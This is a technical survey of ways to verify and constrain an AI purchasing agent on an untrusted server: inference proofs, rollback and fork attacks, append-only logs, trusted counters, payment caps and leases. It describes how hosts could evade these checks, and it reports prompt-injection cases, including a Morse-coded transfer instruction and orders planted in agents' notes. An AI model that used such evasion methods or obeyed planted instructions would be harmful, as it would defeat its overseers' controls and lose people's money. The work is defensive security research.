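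Solberg's own system, Sable, proves long replies from smaller models, also on a single graphics processor:

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |

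The systems ran on different hardware, so the table shows the scale of each but is not a fair comparison. FlashProve is also much slower when it handles one request at a time. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives that speed as 17 tokens per second, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens.

Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If the purchasing agent used a model of that size and took ten turns to place an order, proving every turn would cost about 64 cents and take about 15 minutes of processor time. That is tolerable for a $42 order that nobody needs within the hour, but not for a busy service. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it proves, and FlashProve uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much processor time as ordinary software processing the same text.

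### The gap between the proved model and the served one

These proofs work with whole numbers, whereas providers normally run models with rounded decimals, so both systems define an integer version of the model and prove statements about that version. The proofs' arithmetic also wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 15 and 3 are the same number. A careless proof could therefore let the host replace one number with another that the arithmetic treats as equal. Sable's numbers wrap around at 2,130,706,433, and Solberg limits every intermediate result so that none reaches that value.

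The integer version differs slightly from the original model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two newer models, Sable's versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. The provider could therefore offer the integer version as a separate product, but it can't use the proof to certify replies from the original model.

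FlashProve has the same problem. According to Solberg, the most likely token in its integer model differed from that in the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one text. If such differences were independent, a 100-token reply would have about a 0.09% chance (0.932¹⁰⁰) of matching throughout. Consistent with that estimate, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, citing FlashProve's documentation, that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model at every position. An honest provider that served the ordinary model would therefore fail the strict check.

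FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, too few for many agents' instructions and tool descriptions. By default, each proof covers a single token. An optional policy checks every token in a reply, but its standard is looser than requiring each to be the most likely token. The proofs hide the model's weights, as a company needs them to if it sells access to a closed model. Sable covers the whole reply, including random choices of words, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model, and so recommends Sable only for open models.

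A flaw in FlashProve's fast verifying program could also let a false proof through, even if the mathematics is right. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to confirm the protocol. But the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, Help Net Security reports.

### Recomputing within a tolerance

If the verifier has a copy of the model, it can repeat the calculation. Honest machines round differently, so the verifier has to accept small differences. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as it generates text. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy and compares fingerprints. Checking the text this way is faster than generating it, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together.

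TOPLOC's fingerprints use 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 33 kilobytes for 4,096 tokens. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. It suits the bookkeeper if the firm runs an open model and she has access to a second machine. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such methods, including DiFR, require the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, none of which a customer of a closed model has.

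A verifier can save work by checking only random samples. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to a record of the whole calculation and then open randomly chosen paths through it. With Llama-2-7B, they measured 5.8 milliseconds for the commitment and 12.4 milliseconds for the check, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. In exchange for this speed, their method relies on what they call separability assumptions instead of cryptographic ones.

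If a fraction σ of the calculation is false and the verifier checks *k* random parts, it finds at least one false part with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

If a verifier checks 20 random samples of the work, a provider that falsifies half of it escapes detection about once in a million attempts, while one that falsifies a thousandth of it escapes detection 98% of the time.

Song combines samples with cryptographic proofs, so that a provider can keep its weights secret and run its ordinary model. Each sampled part must agree with a reference calculation to within a certified rounding error. In calibration tests on five models, this rule rejected none of about 3.8 million honest parts. A provider might keep trying until the samples miss its errors, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and takes 105 samples from each of three groups. The evidence for the complete system is still limited. An independent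 researcher wrote the preprint, and the main proof demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

By default, Song's check tolerates errors in just under half of the calculation and violations of the sampling rule in just under half of the tokens. It can still catch a provider that runs a cheaper model to save money, because such a provider gets almost everything wrong. But a host could divert an order by changing only the seller's name, which might be three tokens out of 50, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. A supplier worried about a particular order needs a method that covers every token.

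### Letting a referee settle disputes

Another approach does no checking until somebody objects. Two servers run the same request and commit to a hash of the model's state after every step. If their final hashes match, the verifier accepts the answer. If not, a referee finds the first step on which they disagree:

1. The referee compares the hashes from halfway through. If they match, the dispute began in the second half, and otherwise in the first.
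2. It halves the remaining part in the same way until a single step is left.
3. The servers agree on the state before that step, so the referee recomputes the step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

If each layer's work on each token counts as one step, a 50-token reply from a 64-layer model takes 3,200 steps. The referee would need at most 12 comparisons to find the disputed step, and would then do one small calculation instead of running the model.

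With an honest referee, one honest server is enough, however many others lie, whereas a majority vote needs five servers to tolerate two liars. But if every server lies in the same way, nobody objects and the verifier accepts the false answer. Song criticizes Verde, a recent system of this type, for this weakness. Honest servers must also produce identical numbers, because the referee would otherwise treat a rounding difference as a lie. Thinking Machines Lab showed that ordinary software doesn't meet this condition even at temperature 0.

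Some versions use one server and let outsiders challenge its answers within a fixed period. If nobody objects, they need little more computation than a single run. But the supplier has to wait for the period to end before it ships the paper, and someone must have a reason to spend money on checking.

### Choosing among valid runs

A valid proof shows that a run took place, but not that it was the only one, so proofs don't prevent cherry-picking. If one honest run in ten picks the shop that the host prefers, ten tries give the host a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of getting a valid proof for that shop. With a notary, the host must notarise every attempt, so ten tries take 25 seconds at 2.5 seconds a call. With a proof of the calculation, the host can first generate ten answers, which takes little compute, and then prove only the one it prefers.

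An agent that works in several steps gives the host more chances to steer the result. Suppose an order goes to the host's preferred shop only if the model makes three choices in a row, each with a one in ten probability. Each call to the model contains the whole transcript, so the host can repeat the first call until it likes the answer, then the second, then the third. This takes about 30 calls on average, compared with about 1,000 complete runs if the host had to start over each time. Every step of the resulting trace is still genuine.

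Proofs still restrict the host to actions the agent could take. By running the agent to completion *n* times, the host can raise the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of *n*. If an honest agent would pick a certain shop once in 10,000 runs, ten attempts give the host a 0.1% chance of getting that choice. A firm can reduce the danger by designing an agent whose important decisions hardly vary between runs.

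A better remedy is to take control of the randomness away from the host. Sable derives its random choices from a nonce that the client supplies, so repeating the same request gives the same reply. The client must issue only one nonce per request, and the host must not be able to change the prompt. If the host could list the shops in a different order, each order would give it another draw. Song's design also mixes in a nonce from the provider, and doesn't protect against a provider that tries many nonces. A notarised call to an ordinary model service leaves the randomness with the service, so the host can call again for a different reply. The notary could count the calls but can't read them, so the host could claim the extra calls were for different work.

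The host can also reuse an old proof. The proof for last Tuesday's order of six reams is still valid this Tuesday, and Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't detect the reuse. A fresh nonce from the supplier would detect it. They also suggest randomness beacons, which are public services that publish a new random number at regular intervals. If the prompt has to contain the latest number, the run can't have happened before the service published it.

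Finally, the host may control the agent's inputs. A certified price is what a service reported at a certain moment, and the host can choose that moment. It might start the agent only when its preferred shop is the cheapest. The stock count reaches the agent through the rented server, so no proof of the later steps can show that the paper was running low. The storeroom could sign its counts, but the record of earlier spending comes from the agent itself. If the host starts Tuesday afternoon's run with Tuesday morning's record, the model and the spending check will both work correctly from a total of $0, and every step will have a valid proof.

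## Rolled-back, copied and suppressed agent state

A signature shows which key signed a record, but not whether a newer record exists. Suppose the purchasing agent runs in a TEE on the rented server, and encrypts and signs its spending record with keys the host can't read. The record has to survive a restart, so the agent stores it on the server's disk. The host can't read or forge the record, but it can copy every version and choose which one the agent gets back.

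### Five days' allowance in one day

Rollback means restarting an agent from an old but genuine copy of its state. On Tuesday the host could do this as follows:

1. At nine in the morning, the agent saves a record that shows $0 spent, and the host copies the file.
2. The agent spends $100 and saves a new record that shows $100.
3. The host stops the agent, puts the nine o'clock file back and restarts it.
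4. The agent checks the signature, decrypts the file and reads $0, so it has another $100 to spend.

The host can falsify the stock count to trigger each new order. After *r* restores, the agent has spent $100 × (*r* + 1). After four restores, it has spent $500, or five days' allowance, but the file on disk still shows $100.

When a host rolls an agent back to an earlier state, every signature is still valid, and the attestation report is correct because nobody changed the code. An accurate clock doesn't help much, because at three in the afternoon, a record from nine in the morning looks the same as the record of an agent that has bought nothing all day. Companies that run services in TEEs have therefore had to add their own rollback protection. Rollback also gives the host another way to rerun the agent until it produces an answer the host likes.

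The host can reach the same $500 without restoring anything. It starts five copies of the agent from the nine o'clock file and connects each to a different shop. Running several copies of one agent from the same state and showing each to different parties is called forking. Each copy spends $100 and its recorded total never falls, so a check for falling totals would find nothing. Each shop sees a customer that stays within its cap. In the evening the host keeps one of the five records and deletes the others.

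If all five orders went to one supplier, that supplier could see the overspending in its own order list. The defences below matter most when no single outsider sees all the orders.

### Chained hashes

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also covers everything before it, like the running hash used for the measurement in an attestation report. The latest hash is the head of the log. Suppose Tuesday's log records the start of the day, an order of paper for $42 and an order of toner for $58, with hashes *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃. Changing the paper order to $4 would change *h*₂ and *h*₃.

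Without changing any entry, the host can also cut off the last two and present a log that contains only the start of the day, with the genuine head *h*₁. The bookkeeper can detect this only if she already has *h*₂ or *h*₃, because no log without the purchases produces those values. If she last received a head at nine in the morning, the shortened log will pass her check. The agent could therefore include its current head in every order, so that each supplier holds a recent one.

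*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies this kind of log to AI agents and argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their hardware. Its software, PunkGo, uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single root hash remains. Proving that one entry is in a log of 10,000 takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. A similar proof shows that an older log is the beginning of a newer one. PunkGo typically processes an action in less than 1.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a language model call.

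PunkGo protects the log from the agent, but not from the host. Zhang assumes that the hardware and PunkGo's core program, which he calls a kernel, work correctly. He acknowledges that anyone with administrator rights could stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Running PunkGo in a TEE and comparing its root hashes elsewhere would address this, but he leaves both to future work. He also calls the kernel "verified", although he leaves a machine-checked proof of its code to future work too. The log is much more useful to an owner who wants to know what her own agent did than to a supplier that suspects the owner, because she could rewrite it.

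### Comparing histories

An outsider with one head can detect a rollback past that point, but two outsiders may hold heads from different branches of a fork. *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* (Mazières, Li and Shasha, early 2000s) describes how users of a shared file server could discover such a fork. Li, Krohn and colleagues built a file system with this protection in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (2004), partly because of a 2003 break-in at Debian, a free operating system. An attacker had gained full control of Debian's main code server, and the administrators had to halt development for several days while they looked for damage.

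In the simplest version of the design, users sign the complete history of the file system with every operation. Before adding to the history, each user's computer checks the signatures and makes sure that the user's own last operation is still there. The purchasing agent's suppliers could keep a shared history of its orders in the same way. Suppose the host forks the agent on Tuesday and sends one order to a paper shop and another to a toner shop:

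| Who signs | History after the order |
|---|---|
| Paper shop | Start of day; $100 of paper |
| Toner shop | Start of day; $100 of toner |

Neither shop's history is the beginning of the other's. If the toner shop had merely received an old copy, its history would be the beginning of the paper shop's. The host now has to keep the two shops apart forever, because anything the toner shop signs later will belong to a history without the paper order, and the paper shop will reject it.

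This guarantee is called fork consistency. If one user accepts another's operation, both had the same view of the history up to that operation. A dishonest server can still hide a change, but it must then hide all later changes on that branch too. Mazières and colleagues saw this as turning a subtle failure into one people would easily notice.

Signing and sending complete histories would soon become impractical, so SUNDR uses version numbers. Each user signs a list of the latest version they have seen from every user. Suppose the paper shop signs (paper 3, toner 1) and the toner shop signs (paper 2, toner 2). If the server were honest, the later list would have numbers at least as high for both shops. Here each list has a higher number for only one shop, so neither shop had seen the other's latest order. With this method, SUNDR performed about as well as NFS, a common network file system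 that offers no such protection.

According to Li and colleagues, fork consistency is the strongest integrity guarantee possible unless some trusted party is online. It doesn't prevent forks, though. If the bookkeeper compares the two shops' heads every evening, she will discover Tuesday's fork, but both orders may already have left the warehouse. If nobody compares them, the host can keep the fork going.

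Li and colleagues suggest a "time stamp box", a trusted machine that adds an entry every five seconds. Like any honest user, the box continues only one history, so users who see its entries know that the server can't have separated them for longer than five seconds. The shops could use the box to prevent overspending as well as detect it, by waiting for its next entry before shipping. The paper shop would see that entry and ship, while the toner shop, on the other branch, would never see it and so wouldn't ship. A few seconds' delay hardly matters for office supplies, but everyone has to trust the box, and the host can stop all shipments by cutting the box off.

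### Counters that the host can't reset

Outsiders have to communicate to compare histories, but a small trusted device attached to the host can make this unnecessary. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues proposed one that keeps a log in *Attested Append-Only Memory* (2007). The host can add entries and discard old ones to save space, but it can't replace an entry. To check whether recent entries are missing, the bookkeeper sends a nonce and asks for a signed statement of the last entry. The device always reports the real last entry and includes her nonce, so the host can't reuse an earlier statement.

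*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues) reduces the device to little more than a counter and a secret key, simple enough to connect by USB. The host submits the hash of a message and a new counter value. If the new value is at least as high as the current one, the device signs the hash together with the old and new values, then updates the counter. A signature that moves the counter from 7 to 8 ties that message to 8, and the device will never tie another message to the same value. The host can create new counters but can't reset an old one, because each new counter gets an identity the device has never used.

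The purchasing agent could use such a counter to protect its record:

1. Before sending an order, the agent saves a new record that already includes the purchase.
2. It asks the device to move the counter from 7 to 8 and sign the record's hash.
3. It sends the order only after checking the device's signature.
4. After a restart, it sends the device a nonce and asks for the current value. It then accepts only the record that the device tied to that value.

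If the host restores record 5, the agent sees that the counter is at 8 and refuses to continue. If the host starts five copies from record 7, one of them moves the counter to 8 and places its order. When another copy tries to do the same, the device's signature shows that the counter was already at 8 instead of 7, and that copy stops.

The order of the steps matters when the server crashes. In the original loop, a crash at the wrong moment could make the agent buy the paper twice. With the counter, a crash after step 2 leaves a record of a purchase the agent never made. The agent may lose $42 of its daily allowance, but it can't exceed the cap. The device also stores its most recent signatures, so a power cut just after the counter moves doesn't leave the agent without a valid record.

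The agent also has to know which device to ask, because the host could otherwise buy a second one and start again from zero. Chun and colleagues treat the device's key as part of the machine's identity. The firm could include this key in the agent's measured settings, but it would then have to approve every replacement device.

The counter's location determines which attackers it can work against. Chun and colleagues considered a separate trusted service, dedicated hardware and three kinds of software isolation on the same machine. All five can work against an intruder who has taken over the application, but only the separate service and the hardware also work against a malicious owner, who could replace the isolating software. A remote service is slower, but an agent that orders paper twice a week can wait for it. The service's operator or the device's maker could still help the host deceive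 everyone.

### Why three replicas can now tolerate one liar

Tolerating *f* lying replicas normally requires 3*f* + 1 replicas, so that any two quorums share an honest member. Tolerating *f* crashes requires only 2*f* + 1. Levin and colleagues, who credit Chun and colleagues with the insight, attribute this difference entirely to equivocation, which means sending conflicting messages to different replicas. If every replica has a trusted log or counter, a faulty replica can't vote differently in two quorums, so the quorums can share just one member, even a faulty one, and 2*f* + 1 replicas are enough.

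In the earlier example with replicas A, B and C, the dishonest C approved the paper with A and then the toner with B, which took the day's total to $130. Suppose each replica now has a trusted device, and A and C approve the paper as purchase 1. C's device has tied C's vote on purchase 1 to the paper. If C votes for the toner as purchase 2, B detects that it missed purchase 1 and must retrieve it first. If C sends no vote, B has to wait for A, which has a record of the paper. Either way, B updates its total to $80 and rejects the toner.

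Chun and colleagues built this trusted log into PBFT. Replicas attach a device's statement to every message and handle one request at a time. Replacing the primary takes an extra round, in which the replicas create a fresh nonce so that a faulty replica can't use an old statement to conceal its latest vote. A file system on the modified PBFT was about 4% slower than on the ordinary version and 24% slower than on a single unprotected server. The team implemented the log in software, so the slowdown could differ with a hardware device.

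A firm could also keep four replicas and use the logs only to protect the replies to clients. Ordinary PBFT with four replicas guarantees nothing once two are faulty. With this arrangement, two faulty replicas may stop the service, but they can't get clients to accept conflicting histories. This suits a spending record, where a late order does less harm than a false total.

The devices don't stop a replica such as C from reporting the same false price to everyone. Honest replicas must form a majority to outvote it, which again requires their answers to match.

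### A small part that can only crash

The reasoning above assumes that the trusted device may crash but never gives false output, while the rest of the machine may behave arbitrarily. Hammar and Li (2026), in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, call this the hybrid failure model and credit it to Correia and colleagues. Crashes of the trusted device are easy to handle because a timeout can detect them. With ten replicas, the hybrid model allows four to be faulty at once, compared with three in the ordinary Byzantine model.

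Besides counting, the trusted part of each machine in Hammar and Li's design runs a small control program that monitors alerts and decides when to restart the replica with a new operating system. Restarts matter because the limit applies only to simultaneous faults, so a group of ten can survive any number of break-ins over a year if it repairs replicas quickly enough. In their model, failures also make further failures more likely. A replica that normally has a 5% chance of failing in each step has a 15% chance when two replicas it depends on have failed.

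Proposed ways to build the trusted part include a secure coprocessor, a smartcard and a formally verified virtualisation layer. As with the counter, a virtualisation layer can restrain an intruder but not the cloud operator, who controls that layer. The assumption that the trusted part can only crash therefore depends partly on who has access to the machine. A restarted replica may have an old copy of its record on disk, so it must also fetch the record from the other replicas or check its copy against a counter.

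### Restoring an agent without restoring its budget

A strict counter also blocks useful restores, such as when a faulty update damages the purchasing agent's instructions and the firm wants last week's version back. In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier defences for treating every rollback as an attack, which prevents recovery from corruption or a bad configuration. Their system, Rebound, permits rollbacks that a policy authorises and makes them auditable.

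The firm may want to restore some parts of an agent's state, such as its instructions, but should never roll back others, such as the amount of money spent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) separates the two for agents that change their own code, produce several successors and sometimes return to an earlier version. A hash can identify the agent's code and settings, but each launched version, called a generation, also gets a new sequence number and its own share of authority. When the firm restores last week's code, it creates a new generation, and the $100 that earlier generations spent still counts as spent.

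The same rule covers copies. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors, each with acceptable changes. If a system checks each successor separately and gives it the parent's limit, the pair can spend 200. Limits on actions can fail in a similar way. If one copy can read confidential prices and the other can send messages to outsiders, together they can leak the prices, though nobody authorised that combination. Zhu and Wang make the parent divide what it has left between its successors. If the purchasing agent forks after spending $30, its two successors might receive $40 and $30, and the parent loses its authority in the same transaction. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave the parent and its successors active together.

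A ledger outside the agents records these shares, and a broker checks every protected action against it. Zhu and Wang prove that authority can't multiply, even if an attacker controls every version of the agent. The proof assumes that nobody can rewrite the ledger, that every protected action goes through an honest broker and that the ledger records every descendant. A ledger on the rented server's disk would violate the first assumption, since the host could roll it back along with the agent. The firm would have to keep the ledger with an outside service or tie it to a trusted counter. A payment service that enforced the spending limit itself could serve as both ledger and broker.

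The experiments are better evidence for the rules than for the prototype's readiness for use. The prototype made the expected choice in all 32 test decisions, in two separately built versions, and passed all 16 tests in which the team crashed it partway through a change. The team also connected it to two existing systems for self-modifying agents. However, the prototype relies on a fixed list of who controls which component, and it doesn't check signatures or confirm who is calling it. It would need both checks before being used against a real attacker.

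### Entries that never reach the log

All these defences protect what the agent or its host has already recorded. If an administrator of the rented server types an order and sends it with the supplier's password, the agent's log contains no entry to alter or roll back. Numbered entries reveal a gap only if the missing event received a number. PunkGo is designed to record every action that passes through its kernel, but it does not record actions that bypass the kernel.

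The same problem limits fork consistency. Li and colleagues describe a user who goes online, changes a file and leaves. A second user then arrives without knowing that the first was there. The server can discard the change without the second user detecting it, because the old history looks complete. The two would discover the loss if they spoke to each other, or if the first came back and looked for the change.

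A log can therefore reveal an omission only to somebody who has reason to expect an entry. The purchasing agent could give the bookkeeper that reason by sending her a signed message at six every evening, even on days without purchases. The message would contain her nonce, the counter value and the number of warnings the agent had issued that day. If the host had withheld a warning about a suspicious stock count, the bookkeeper would see that she had received fewer warnings than the agent had issued. The host could suppress the evening message too, but she would notice by five past six that it was missing. She still couldn't tell a dishonest host from a power cut, so the firm would need a rule for both cases, such as suspending the agent's account until someone has investigated.

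More frequent messages shorten the time in which the host can hide something, but they don't help people who aren't expecting a message. The supplier receives an order once or twice a week, on no fixed day, so it has no reason to notice if the host drops one. The first person to notice may be whoever finds that the paper has run out.

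## Keeping authority off the host

The firm can also assume that the rented server will lie. To limit the damage, it gives the server only enough authority for the day's work and leaves the rest with other parties.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two losses that show the danger of giving an agent unrestricted control of a wallet. In the first, an attacker hid a transfer instruction in Morse code, and a bot with direct access to a crypto wallet sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. In the second, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 and received tokens worth about $450,000, by the operator's estimate. A host that controlled either wallet could have made the same transfer, though neither case involved a dishonest host. A daily limit of $500, enforced by someone other than the host, would have kept each loss to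 $500 whatever the cause.

### Limits kept by the payment provider

The purchasing agent's $100 cap began as a line of code on the rented server. The firm can move it to a payment provider by giving the agent a card with its own limit. Mercury's *Agent cards* describes such a card and mentions office supplies as one use. With Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a firm can restrict a card to certain categories of merchant and cap each purchase or the total over a period. When a purchase arrives, Stripe checks the funds, the card's status and these limits, according to its *Issuing authorizations*. Stripe's *spending controls* explains that the limits apply before Stripe asks the firm to approve the purchase, so a careless approval can't override them.

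The check itself is simple. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, blocks a request if

spent today + amount > daily budget.

It matters who stores the first number. If the provider does, the host gains nothing by restoring the agent's morning record or changing the server's clock, and five copies of the agent would share a single $100.

The provider must also process competing requests one at a time. Suppose the agent has spent $80 and two $15 orders arrive together. If both checks read $80, both orders pass and the total reaches $110. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for delegating payments and other business decisions, prevents this with a ledger that reserves money for one request before considering the next. The second check would then read $95, and the order would be rejected.

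Single-use cards can enforce a total too. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a ledger reserves an amount *r*ⱼ for each payment *j*, the provider issues a card with a limit *u*ⱼ, and merchants charge *a*ⱼ. If the reservations add up to no more than the budget *B*, then

Σ*a*ⱼ ≤ Σ*u*ⱼ ≤ Σ*r*ⱼ ≤ *B*.

This requires the provider to count fees and retries toward each limit and to accept no charge without a card or similar instruction. The ledger must also be kept off the server, or the host could erase old reservations and request more cards.

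*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and proposes enforcing limits inside the agent's program. It uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that spends the same budget twice. This catches programmers' mistakes, but a dishonest host can compile a different program.

Even if the provider enforces the cap, the host can waste $100 a day by ordering paper nobody needs, or by buying from a shop it owns if that shop belongs to a permitted category. If the bookkeeper reads the card statement once a week, the loss can reach $700 before she notices. Restricting the card to one supplier and fixing the delivery address would make theft harder, but the host could still spend the whole allowance at nine in the morning, and a real order at noon would fail.

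The firm must also make sure the server cannot change the limit. Stripe's example commands for setting limits use the account's secret key, so a host with that key could raise its own cap. The program that gives the firm's approval must also run somewhere other than the rented server, because otherwise the host could approve its own purchases.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential is a password, token or key that a service accepts as proof of permission. The password to the supplier's account might let its holder place orders, change the delivery address and read old invoices until someone changes it. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents with shared keys for online services. They recommend that permissions narrow each time one party delegates a task to another.

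A one-time card is about as narrow as a payment credential can be. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a service in which a person reviews each request before the agent receives a card or token, which the service can restrict to an amount, a currency and a merchant. A dishonest host with a $42 card for the office supplier can still buy $42 of the wrong goods there. It can also request a card for paper when the storeroom is full, because the person approving the request sees only the information in it.

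*Provable Authority* requires human approval only for larger sums. In its example, a company's agent pays a $3,800 invoice from an established vendor without asking, but a $50,000 payment to a new vendor needs a manager's approval. That approval covers only that payment and doesn't change the agent's limits. The manager should read the details on a device that the host doesn't control, because a dishonest host could display one payment and submit another.

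A short token lifetime limits what an intruder can do after losing access. If tokens last an hour and the firm removes the intruder at noon, any token he copied stops working by one o'clock. But while he controls the server, he can request a new token every hour. *Provable Authority* also ties each token to a key that its holder must use, so a thief who intercepts only the token can't use it. This doesn't stop the host, which has the token and can use the key.

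### Signing keys in a separate device

The firm could keep the agent's signing key in a small device that attaches to the server and never releases the key. An intruder then can't take the key, but he can have the device sign anything until he loses access to it.

In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) uses a device of this kind, the Enclaweder, which signs a 32-byte hash on request. The device protects the key but doesn't stop an intruder from using it, and the hash doesn't show whether an order is for $42 or $4,200. In Metere's tests, the device made about 20 signatures a second, so an intruder with one hour could obtain about 72,000.

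To prevent misuse of the key as well, the device has to apply a rule. It could read the whole order, keep its own running total and refuse any order that would take the day's total above $100. The host could then get at most $100 of bad orders signed each day. Alternatively, the device could show each order on its own screen and wait for the bookkeeper to press a button. That works until the host sends her so many requests that she stops reading them. Metere leaves on-device confirmation to future work.

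### Signatures that need several hosts

A threshold signature divides the power to sign among several machines. The firm splits one key into shares for three servers, and any two can produce a signature together without reconstructing the key. The supplier checks the signature with a single public key, as it would any other.

Small numbers show how this works in one family of schemes. Let the secret key be 5, and let the servers hold the points 8, 11 and 14 on the line 5 + 3*t*, for *t* = 1, 2 and 3. If *H* is a value computed from the order, the correct signature is 5*H*. The first server contributes 8*H* and the second 11*H*, and anyone can combine them:

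2 × 8*H* − 11*H* = 5*H*.

In a real scheme, *H* belongs to a mathematical structure in which nobody can feasibly work back from 8*H* to 8.

If *t* of *n* servers must sign an order, *t* − 1 dishonest servers can't forge one, and the others can still sign if up to *n* − *t* refuse. With two of three, one dishonest server can neither buy paper alone nor block a purchase. This assumes the honest servers check each order themselves. If they sign whatever another server forwards, one dishonest server can get a forged order signed.

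Threshold signing doesn't prevent double voting either. In the earlier example with replicas A, B and C, the dishonest C could help A sign the paper order and then help B sign the toner order, and the total would again reach $130. Nobody could tell from the signatures that C had signed both, because a combined signature need not reveal who contributed. Metere rejected consensus protocols with threshold signatures for this reason. He wanted each machine to sign separately, so that its signatures could prove it had voted twice.

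### Permission that lapses

To cancel a credential, the firm has to notify whoever accepts it, and an attacker may be able to block that message. A lease avoids this because it ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. For example, the payment provider could keep the agent's card active for one day at a time, and the bookkeeper could renew it each morning from her own computer. If she didn't, the provider would decline the agent's next purchase.

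The host could still spend that day's allowance before the lease ran out. It could also send her a falsely reassuring report, so she should base her decision on the provider's list of charges. The provider also has to enforce the lease, because the host could ignore a lease enforced only on the rented server.

### How Enclawed grants and withdraws permission

Metere's system, Enclawed, applies leases to agents on supercomputers. Such an agent starts simulations with the full authority of its user, and one command can commit thousands of node-hours (hours of work by one machine in the cluster). Enclawed has three parts:

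- A launch gate reads every command the agent issues and compares it with a written policy, which may limit the program, the number of processes and the running time. It refuses any launch command that it can't fully interpret. No language model takes part in the decision.
- A group of coordinators keeps a shared record of which processes hold a lease.
- A supervisor runs beside each process of a job. It pauses the process when the lease lapses and kills it if the device reports tampering or the coordinators evict it.

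In Metere's threat model, an attacker may hijack the agent through its prompt, take over the gateway (the machine that runs the agent and the launch gate), or take over a machine that runs part of the job. It assumes that any control found only on a compromised gateway is lost. Up to *f* of 3*f* + 1 coordinators may lie, and outsiders may replay old messages. The device must remain intact, and physical attacks on it are out of scope.

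A process obtains its lease as follows:

1. The supervisor sends a heartbeat, a short message with a new sequence number and the device's status, "clean" or "dirty". The device signs it.
2. A coordinator that receives a clean heartbeat proposes a lease, and a quorum of coordinators must approve it. A sequence number can't earn a lease twice, so old heartbeats are worthless.
3. The supervisor counts the lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat, and subtracts a safety margin. A slow reply therefore shortens the lease instead of extending it.
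4. Every 100 milliseconds, the supervisor checks that the lease is still valid.

Any change of membership or policy cancels all leases, and every process must apply again under the new rules.

The coordinators automatically evict any member that has signed evidence against itself. This evidence is a dirty heartbeat for a process, or a pair of conflicting signatures on the same decision for a coordinator. Ordinary voting does not always produce this evidence, because a dishonest coordinator can vote for one decision in an early round and another in a later round without signing two votes in the same round. Enclawed therefore adds a final statement, which each coordinator may sign only once per decision.

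With four coordinators and a quorum of three, two conflicting decisions can both pass only if at least two coordinators sign both final statements, and anyone can check their signatures. Metere tested this rule with a program that explored 90 million possible states and found no exception, but the model covered only one decision and two rounds of voting.

### Attacks on Enclawed

Metere ran twelve scenarios against a simulation with 16 processes and four coordinators, and reports that all ended fail-closed, with no permission granted by mistake. One of the twelve was a control run without an attack. The others included these:

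| Attack | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Stop two coordinators for 14 seconds | All processes paused after 3.2 s and resumed 1.3 s after the restart |
| Replay 623 old heartbeats | No lease renewed |
| One coordinator signs conflicting votes | The others evicted it and the job finished |
| Two coordinators sign conflicting final statements | The group evicted both, without accepting conflicting decisions |
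| Two coordinators withhold their votes | All processes paused, and nobody was evicted |
| Remove one process's device | The supervisor killed the process in 54 ms and the job stopped |

Another experiment used 16 agents with Gemma 4, a small open model. Metere planted orders in the notes that two agents read and in the prompts of two others. The orders called for an oversized job and for a copy of the user's home directory. Over five runs, the attacked agents attempted 24 of these launches. The gate denied all of them and allowed all 108 legitimate launches. The planted launches broke simple rules about size and software, so the result gives little evidence of how the gate would handle an attacker who stays within the policy.

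Supervision added about three seconds to the start of a job, which is a lot for a 12-second test but less than 0.1% of an hour-long job. It didn't measurably slow the calculation itself.

The guarantees don't cover wrong results from permitted work. In the main run with agents, only five of the 16 ran the right simulation and reported a pressure within 1% of the figure in their own logs. Some reported a sum instead of an average, and one reported zero because its search had matched nothing. The gate had correctly allowed all of those simulations. Similarly, a payment provider can enforce the purchasing agent's cap without knowing whether the office needs paper. Metere advises sites to fix the inputs themselves and recalculate important results from the program's own output.

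### Which guarantees need the device

Enclawed can run with software keys, but anyone who takes over a host can then copy and use them. Any guarantee meant to hold after a host is compromised therefore needs the device. The launch gate works without the device, and leases still expire without it, provided the gateway and the supervisors are honest.

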